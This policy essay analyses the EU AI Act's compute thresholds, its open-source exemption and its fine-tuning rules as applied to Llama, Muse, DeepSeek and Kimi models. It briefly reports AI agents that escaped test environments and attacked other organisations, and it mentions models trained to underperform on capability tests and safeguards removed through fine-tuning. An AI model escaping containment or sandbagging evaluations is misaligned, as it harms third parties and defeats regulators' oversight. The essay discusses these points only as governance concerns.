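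The exemption reduces developers' paperwork but not their safety testing, since the Act requires none for ordinary models. Exempt developers also don't have to keep the file where officials would normally look up a model's training compute, but they must still track that figure because the exemption ends if the model crosses 10^25 FLOP.

### Why the exemption ends for models with systemic risk

When a model crosses the threshold, open and closed developers both take on the safety duties, but an open developer also regains the three duties that its licence had removed. The Commission says only that an open licence is not sufficient to excuse the provider of such a model. Its reasoning is probably that a published architecture does not show whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, so officials need the developer's own records and test results. Open release can also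 add to the risk. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists how a developer distributes a model, and the possibility of removing its safeguards, among the factors that influence systemic risk.

The Act requires notice early enough to be useful for open models. A provider must estimate its training compute before the main run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The notice must give the compute estimate to two significant digits and explain how the provider calculated it. Under these rules, Meta would have had to notify the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B once it had set the compute budget for training. It would not have needed approval to publish the weights, but it would have had to assess the risks of doing so.

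Some of the later duties are harder to carry out once the weights are public. Providers must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and the Commission can order them to recall a model from the market, but providers cannot change or withdraw copies that other people already hold.

### Llama 3's licence under the guidelines

Paragraphs 76 to 92 of the guidelines set out the conditions for the exemption. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, the provider must not charge for any of this, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. Meta meets the last condition, since it published the weights and described the models' design in detail, but it fits the licence condition less well.

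Llama's 700-million-user clause is enough to disqualify it from the exemption. The Commission says a free and open-source licence cannot require additional permission once a product's monthly users exceed a certain number. The clause affects only a handful of companies, but the exemption depends on what the licence permits everyone to do. Meta therefore cannot claim the exemption even for copies downloaded by people the clause does not affect.

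The same clause might also count as a form of payment. The Commission excludes from the exemption models that are free for some users but cost money above a certain scale. Llama's licence doesn't set a price for the largest companies and only lets Meta refuse them a licence, so this is less certain.

The download process raises another problem, because Meta required users to share contact details. The Commission treats compulsory collection of personal data like a charge, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. Providers may verify users' identities for safety, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Whether Meta's form passes depends on how Meta uses the contact details.

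Llama's acceptable-use policy is a smaller obstacle to the exemption than it may seem. An open licence must generally allow any use, but it can restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. Llama's ban on operating critical infrastructure could meet this test, since a mistake in running a power grid can endanger many people. Its ban on military uses is harder to justify, because it could cover low-risk tasks such as drafting payroll letters for an army office.

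The naming rules are also borderline. A licence can require users to credit the original developer, and the "Built with Llama" label probably counts as credit. Requiring developers to start a new model's name with "Llama" goes further than ordinary credit. The April licence's ban on using Llama to improve other language models was a clearer defect, and Meta dropped it in July.

Meta could probably have qualified for the open-source exemption while keeping most of its safety terms if it had removed the user limit and used the contact details only for security. For the 8B and 70B models, this would have cut its ordinary duties from five to two. Both models fall between the two European thresholds, so which duties apply depends on the licence.

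The 405B model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure that Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* also attributes to the Austrian regulator RTR. This is well above the systemic-risk threshold, so Meta would have to meet every duty in the table even if it had released the model under Apache 2.0.

### The same rules under Apache 2.0

Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which easily meets the exemption's conditions. Although Meta distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark, the compute that counts for Glimmer is almost certainly below 10^25 FLOP, so Meta has to provide only a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

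Muse Spark Open does not qualify for the exemption, because companies above its revenue limit need Meta's agreement before they can sell access to it. The Commission lists requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses as another example of a disqualifying term. Meta therefore has all the ordinary duties for this model, and the safety duties too if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

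| Model | Qualifying licence | Above 10^25 FLOP | Duties in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | No | No | All ordinary duties |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | Yes | All ordinary and safety duties |
| Muse Glimmer | Yes | Almost certainly not | Copyright policy and data summary |
| Muse Spark Open | No | Unclear | All ordinary duties, perhaps safety duties |

These results depend more on what the Commission counts as open than on risk, since neither Llama's licence nor Apache 2.0 would stop a criminal from misusing the model. The exemption rewards developers for giving up control over legitimate users, which helps small companies and researchers but has little effect on safety either way.

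### Fine-tuners and the one-third rule

People who modify someone else's model usually have no duties as providers. The Commission considers them the provider of a new model only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is:

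(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A company would reach that amount by training the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. At the speed Meta reported for its chips, this would take about 8.8 million H100-hours and cost $26 million at $3 an hour. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly meant for the future.

If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

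| Original model | One third of its training compute | Threshold if the original figure were unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Meta published enough information for anyone to estimate the original figures, so the middle column applies. The difference is largest for the 70B model, whose threshold would have been about 63 times lower if Meta had kept that information secret. A developer that discloses its parameter and token counts therefore raises the threshold at which people who adapt its model take on duties.

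The Commission chose a proportional threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have been easier to reach with a large model than with a small one. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed threshold. The hypothetical company that adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP to Meta's Llama successor has no duties under SB 53, but in the EU it would just pass the one-third threshold of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

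A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company in this example would have to notify the Commission, evaluate its version and meet the other safety duties.

The one-third rule does not deal well with changes that take little compute but make a model more dangerous. Fine-tuning can begin to alter the behaviour of Llama 3.1 405B with about 26 million times less compute than the threshold. Someone who used a similar amount to remove the safeguards would probably not become a provider. The Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes systemic risk, since the compute figure is only an indication. It would then have to find the person responsible and show that they were supplying the model commercially.

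The Commission reasons that a developer cannot foresee how the risk will change when someone modifies its model with more than a third of the original compute, which implies that the Commission expects the developer to plan for smaller modifications. SB 1047 would have left Meta with a similar responsibility for downstream changes, although the EU rule does not share that bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

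### Licences that leave out the EU

Meta has tried to keep some later models away from European developers. Its terms for the Llama 3.2 models that process images (September 2024) and the Llama 4 models (April 2025) give no rights to people who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. European customers may still use products that contain these models. A German university therefore could not legally work with the Llama 4 weights, even though an American company could sell an app built on them in Germany.

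Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid becoming the provider of a model that another company brings into the EU. To do so, it must clearly and unequivocally exclude distribution and use on the EU market, including use in products meant for that market. The company that brings in the product then becomes the model's provider. This could be a heavy burden, because the company would have to summarise training data it had never seen and document a training process it had not carried out.

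Meta's exclusion is probably too narrow to shift that responsibility. It stops European companies from using the weights but expressly allows European customers to use products built with them. If an American company sells such a product in the EU, Meta is likely to remain the provider of the model inside it. A complete exclusion would have protected Meta better but also prevented its American licensees from selling Llama-based products to Europeans.

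A developer that excludes Europeans also cannot claim the open-source exemption, which requires that anyone interested can obtain the model. The exclusion most hurts European researchers and small companies, which the exemption is supposed to help.

### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The provider must supply evidence, such as test results or forecasts of the model's abilities, and the Commission also advises it to describe the architecture, data and training methods. The safety duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider.

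The best argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission says this standard will move as models improve, so a model close to the frontier in 2024 may be far behind it by 2027. Llama 3.1 405B could become such a case. The Llama Team compared it with GPT-4 in 2024, and developers have since released much more capable models. Its compute would count against it, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B exceeds it by a wide margin, at 3.8 times the threshold.

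Safeguards do not help a provider contest the classification. The Commission holds that a model that refuses dangerous requests still poses the risk, and it counts the refusals as risk mitigation by the provider. This rule is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, training compute and the number of registered users, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The number of registered users is a poor measure for open models because nobody can count their copies.

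Duties for a designated model begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. For an open model, designation will often come too late to influence the release. The provider would then have to test a model it has already released, and would also lose the open-source exemption.

### The Code of Practice and Meta's refusal

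The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary. The code has one chapter on transparency, one on copyright, and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

The Code's transparency chapter leaves out open-source models that qualify for the exemption, while the copyright chapter covers them. The safety chapter applies to open and closed models alike, with an adjustment for security. Signatories promise to protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them, and they don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. That makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is publicly available. Each strong open release therefore reduces what the Code requires of companies holding weaker closed models.

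In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Refusing to sign the Code does not reduce Meta's duties under the Act. Meta can design its own procedures, but the Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

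The refusal matters most for models with safety duties, where the Act's broad wording leaves providers many choices. For a model like Muse Glimmer, only the copyright chapter is relevant. Every provider must publish a training-data summary, whether it signed or not, and the Commission provides a separate template for this.

### The deadline for older models

Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring Llama 3 into compliance, as this deadline applies to all models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including every Llama 3 model. Providers don't have to retrain these older models to remove material if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. The European Commission also lets them leave gaps in the training data summary where information is missing, as long as they identify and justify each gap. Meta will find it hard to use this option widely, because it chose and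 filtered the data itself and should know where most of it came from.

The later deadline applies to a model for its whole life, because the Commission counts everything a provider builds on the same main training run as one model, including later fine-tuning. Meta could therefore publish an improved version of Llama 3.1 405B in 2026 and still argue that its duties for that model begin in August 2027. A new model trained from scratch, such as Muse Spark, has to comply from the start. In *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises providers to check each of their models separately.

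Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain products with AI safety components. They did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require changes, restrict a model's availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, so a small open developer could face a much larger fine relative to its turnover than Meta. However, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was.

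The AI Office started with limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. Rules on how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that may lead to fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Open weights make testing easier for the unit because its staff can download a model without asking the developer for access.

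The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

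Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the second group, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put the number at about 20, with about 10 in the safety group, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests. The Commission has not published a full list, so it is unclear whether Meta received one.

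The requests about training data matter more for open models, because the duty to publish a summary applies whatever the licence. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules. A small business using Muse Spark Open could do this if Meta failed to give it the required documentation, but a business using Muse Glimmer could not, since Meta doesn't owe it any.

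By autumn the Commission was concentrating on closed models. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites unnamed Bloomberg sources as saying that formal investigations might begin in December or January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

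These cases could also affect open models, because they raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported. The Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission says that a model's lifecycle and the duty to manage systemic risk both begin with the main training run. If that view prevails, the Commission could examine how a developer handles a powerful model before the developer publishes the weights, when the findings could still change that decision.

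### Whether to raise the threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technical progress makes this necessary (ai-act-law.eu). The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law, and can also add other measures of capability, such as test results.

By 2025 the Commission had two problems with the threshold. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above it, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models above it but would also miss more of the efficient, capable ones, unless the Commission designated those individually. Pinsent Masons thought that DeepSeek's model was highly likely to be considered for designation whatever its training compute.

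According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about AI's dangers, also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the "systemic" classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

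Progress since then has been slow. In an internal note from early 2026, the Commission prioritised reviewing the compute threshold that year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although dozens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. This order is risky because raising the threshold first would make the Commission depend more on designation before it has refined the criteria for it.

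A higher threshold would help developers with genuinely open licences the most. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it and Meta would no longer have safety duties for the model, but Meta would still have all five ordinary duties because of the model's licence. The developer of an equally large model released under Apache 2.0 would need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

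## 2025: capable open models trained below the thresholds

Llama 3.1 405B crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it is a very large dense model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The developers of the strongest open models that followed got similar or better results with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and by the summer of 2025 Meta and Moonshot AI, also a Chinese company, had released other capable open models trained well below the threshold. Developers don't automatically have safety duties in the EU for any of these models, although the Commission could still designate them.

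### Training compute of the new models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold. An estimate based on chip time is similar. DeepSeek used 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, about an eleventh of the chip hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed Meta measured on its own chips, those hours come to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

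Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens.

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta switched to the same design for Llama 4 in April 2025. It reported 17 billion active parameters for both Scout and Maverick, and about 40 trillion training tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick.

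| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |

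DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on about as much text as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, so nearly all of the difference in training compute comes from the number of active parameters.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, compared with 87.3% for Llama 3.1 405B in Meta's tests. A one-point gap means little when each company ran its own test. But DeepSeek also reported that V3 beat every other open model on two harder exams, scoring 75.9% on MMLU-Pro and 59.1% on GPQA. It rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time, though V3 scored lower than both on factual knowledge in English. Even if DeepSeek's own results somewhat overstate V3's performance, the model came close to Llama 3.1 405B or surpassed it with less than a tenth of the compute.

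In its main results, Kimi K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair faults in real software projects, and 66.1 on Tau2-Bench, which tests how well a model uses tools while talking to a customer. These are different kinds of test from the exams Llama 3.1 405B took, so the scores can't be compared directly. However, *Kimi K2* reports that the model beat most open and closed models that answer without reasoning at length first.

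Developers have kept building larger models even as efficiency has improved. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was close to the best closed models at release, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

### How capability outgrew the count

Mixture-of-experts design explains most of the fall in training compute. In DeepSeek-V3, a small part of the network scores the experts for each token. The model then runs the highest-scoring experts, along with some shared ones that process every token. If a few experts processed most of the tokens, the others would learn little, so DeepSeek adjusts the scores after each training step to spread the tokens more evenly. The model can store what it learns in 671 billion parameters while using about 5.5% of them for each token.

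Counting every parameter in the usual formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 9.3 × 10^25 for Kimi K2, both far above the European threshold. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) recommends including the computation for all experts, because the model's performance depends on all of them. But the count based on active parameters already includes the training of every expert, since each one processes some of the tokens. Multiplying all the parameters by all the tokens would count operations that the chips never performed.

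DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. This made training faster and cheaper but did not change the number of operations.

Better data can also reduce the compute a model needs. Hooker cites research in which developers removed duplicate or unhelpful text from the training data without losing performance. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent case. The Korean company SKT trained this model on about 8.5 trillion tokens, down from about 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet it scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The model has 33 billion active parameters, so training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. SKT attributes the gains to better data processing, but it also chose more data about tool-use tasks, so part of the gains may come from training on material closer to the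 tests.

Distillation also saves compute. DeepSeek used it to improve V3's reasoning, with a then-unreleased model from its R1 series as the teacher. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability as much as tenfold. The usual saving may be much smaller. In one set of experiments they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

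Reinforcement learning after the main training can add abilities that a model did not learn well from its training text. The model tries many problems, and the developer rewards attempts that succeed, for instance when a program confirms a math answer. DeepSeek used this method heavily for R1, which it released in January 2025. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that R1 has the same number of parameters as V3 but reasons about as well as OpenAI's o1.

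This stage can take very little compute. V3's post-training took 5,000 chip hours, or 0.2% of the total, not counting the work of creating its teacher model, R1. Even a much larger stage might not change a model's legal status. DeepSeek could have used twice as much compute for reinforcement learning as for V3's main training and still finished just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

A model can also do better if its user lets it compute for longer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and have a program pick the best. In a mathematics example from Pistillo and Villalobos, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times the training compute. On a set of programming problems, using a thousand times more computation per request improved results more than increasing training compute a hundredfold did.

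They compare the two by starting from the model's size. A model in use needs about two operations per parameter to process a token. When a developer divides training compute efficiently between parameters and training tokens, both grow with the square root of that compute. A model trained this way with 10^24 FLOP needs roughly 10^11 operations per token. If a user spends 10^14 operations per token instead, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat the model as if its developer had used 100 times as much training compute, or 10^26 FLOP.

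These gains have limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times more computation, because its performance stops improving long before that. Longer reasoning also makes every answer more expensive, but a criminal who needs only one working attack may accept a cost per answer that a business serving millions of customers could not afford.

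The main laws treat these five sources of capability differently. The table shows which computation each one counts.

| Source of capability | EU AI Act, as the Commission applies it | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts that a token does not use | No | No | No |
| Better data | Only the work of generating synthetic data | No specific rule | No specific rule |
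| Distillation | The student's training, but not the teacher's | The student's training, with no rule on the teacher | No specific rule |
| Reinforcement learning after the main training | Yes | Yes, if the developer did it | Unclear |
| More computation in use | No | No | No |

The last row has not changed as reasoning models have spread. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold nor the UK's emerging code accounted for the computation used to run a model.

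### The criticism of compute as a measure

In her July 2024 essay, published five months before DeepSeek-V3, Hooker concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her evidence came from a public leaderboard of open models, where over two years the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and a growing number of much larger models scored worse than the best small one.

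That evidence concerns parameter counts rather than training compute. Llama 3 8B has less than an eighth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B, but training it took almost as much compute (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 8.4 × 10^23). Some of the small models on the leaderboard improved because their developers trained them on far more text. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B supports Hooker better, because the two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, but DeepSeek-V3 used much less compute.

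Hooker also doubts that anyone can choose the right threshold in advance. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict particular abilities. Programming skill has improved fairly steadily as compute has grown, but other skills have improved erratically. Researchers often base these predictions on fewer than 100 models, since each extra data point requires training another model. Neither EU lawmakers nor the White House explained their choice of threshold.

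A single threshold also treats different kinds of models unevenly. Developers need more compute to reach the same quality in many languages than in one, so the threshold can burden models built for neglected languages. Biological models need much less compute. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for them, but Hooker noted that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. She also objected that the compute count is the same whether or not the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. This matters less for open-weight models, because people who download them can remove the refusals.

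Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* gives policymakers a shorter version of Hooker's argument. She led Cohere's research laboratory, and the company sells language models, so it had an interest in how governments would select models for regulation. Later open releases from other developers support her main factual claim, which makes it easier to accept despite that interest.

Pistillo and Villalobos are more sympathetic to thresholds and look for ways around them so that lawmakers can close the gaps. Besides distillation and using more compute when a model runs, they examine fine-tuning and model expansion. In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and trains the larger version, which learns faster than one trained from scratch. In published experiments, the saving ranged from 20% to 76%. The EU would probably count the compute for both stages, but the larger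 model could still fall below the threshold with abilities that would otherwise have required training above it.

For fine-tuning, they wanted a rule that ignored ordinary adjustments and caught retraining in disguise. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, because that is about how much a developer needs to lower the loss by a clearly measurable 2%:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

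The result depends heavily on the exponent. With Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.05, the same 2% improvement would take about 50% more compute, so a legislator could defend quite different percentages with the same reasoning. The proposal was also meant for Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. SB 53 counts all of a developer's own later training, however small.

### Too wide and too narrow at once

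Developers are using more compute to train their largest models, so more models cross any fixed threshold each year. But better methods also let other developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which leaves a growing number of capable models below the threshold.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is growing quickly. Epoch AI's database showed around 20 on 30 December 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Four months later, Kumar and Manning counted about 30. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. Many of those will be far behind the best models of their day, but officials will still have to process their notifications.

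Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 show how relying on compute alone can lead regulators to examine a weaker model and miss a stronger one. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk, but does not presume this of DeepSeek-V3, a newer open model that beat it on DeepSeek's tests.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but makes the other worse. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and both Llama 4 models, but also Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 32B, the fully open model that a research non-profit trained with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude all of these models and Llama 3.1 405B.

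Heim and Koessler recognised this problem in 2024. More efficient methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given amount of compute then produces a more capable model. But they are also a reason to raise it if the duties are expensive, because they put models of that capability within reach of start-ups and universities. Cheaper chips strengthen only the second reason, because they don't change what a given amount of compute can do. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act confuses the two when it tells the Commission to consider improvements in hardware.

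### The defence of a cheap first filter

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter before testing, so they replied to Hooker that she had misjudged what thresholds are for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute is too poor a guide to risk for a government to use it to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that including too many models does limited harm if the duties are light, as with registration. A developer that can afford a huge training run loses little by telling the government about it, and officials learn who is building the most advanced models. The paper accepts that bans on releasing certain models would need much better evidence. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can test models well themselves.

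This defence is much weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the model never reaches the test that could correct a false alarm. If its weights are open, officials may discover the mistake only after people have copied them.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written when GPT-4 was among the leading models, offers a partial answer. It argues for watching the models trained with the most compute, because new dangerous abilities will probably appear in them first. Efficient open models tend to match older closed ones, so testing large closed models could give officials the early warning that NTIA wanted. Officials would still need some power over the smaller open models when they arrive.

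Compute may keep some legal importance even without a formal threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators could treat high training compute as evidence of risk under existing law. DeepSeek-V3 shows why they should be careful about concluding that a model trained with little compute must be safe.

### Updated and relative thresholds

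Lawmakers could let the threshold move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that this would keep the number of covered models fairly steady, which would deal with the growing workload. But it would still miss efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, because the threshold would be above 10^25 FLOP once the largest training run exceeded 10^26.

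Hooker proposes ranking models each year and examining the top 5% to 10%. The EU sets its poverty-risk line in a similar way, at 60% of median income, so the line rises as people earn more. If officials ranked the 201 models that Epoch AI had identified above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, they would examine about 10 to 20. Hooker would base the ranking on an index that includes results from tests of relevant dangers, with compute as only one part. She would also compare biological models with each other rather than with chatbots.

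Such an index could catch DeepSeek-V3, but an annual ranking works poorly for open-weight models because developers would not know their model's position until officials had seen its competitors, and by then they might have published the weights. Regulators could avoid this by using the previous year's results to set a fixed score for the coming year. Developers would then know before release whether their model needed further examination.

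### Counting the teacher's compute

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two possible rules for distillation. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold, regardless of the student's size. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models by the amount of compute that distillation saves. At their upper estimate of a tenfold saving, the European threshold for such models would fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

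The teacher-based rule targets a developer that trains a very large model, keeps it private and sells only a smaller copy. It would also cover some models with modest abilities. The developer of a phone-sized model distilled from a powerful teacher to summarise emails would have the same duties as the developer of one distilled to find software faults. New York's abandoned clause on distillation was meant to avoid this by also requiring similar capabilities and minimum spending.

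A lower threshold for distilled models is simpler, but which models it covers depends on how much compute officials assume distillation saves. DeepSeek-V3, trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be above a threshold of 10^24. If officials used the 2.5-fold saving found in the experiments, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 and V3 would be below it. V3 also learned only some of its reasoning from R1, so it is unclear whether a threshold for distilled models should apply to it at all.

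Both rules require officials to know which model was used as the teacher. That is easy when a company distils its own model and says so, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. It is much harder when a developer collects answers from a competitor's service or downloads text that a chatbot wrote. The competitor may also keep its training compute secret. Reporting the teacher would bring extra duties, which a dishonest developer would have a good chance of avoiding.

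### Adding capability tests

Capability tests address the problem most directly, because they measure what a model can do no matter how its developer trained it. The AI Act already allows for them. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that a student model trained below 10^25 FLOP could still count as high-impact based on benchmarks and other technical tools.

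Heim and Koessler warn that test results can change with the wording of a question and that a test can rarely prove a model lacks an ability. A developer could also choose easy tests or train its model to do badly on hard ones.

Tests required only above the present European threshold will miss every model in the 2025 group. A better rule could require developers of models above 10^24 FLOP to run a few short, standard tests for dangerous abilities before release, with a full assessment only if the results are worrying. Fewer than 40 organisations had trained such models by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The number has probably grown since then, so the tests would have to stay cheap. The non-profit behind OLMo 2 32B would have to run them, but it would not need the safety programme of a company like Meta.

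The tests would also have to account for the extra computation that users can give a model. Counting this computation toward a training threshold is impractical because the total would depend on how each person used the model, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* observes. Under Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed conversion, a user who gave DeepSeek-V3 a thousand times more computation would raise its total from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP without changing the downloaded file.

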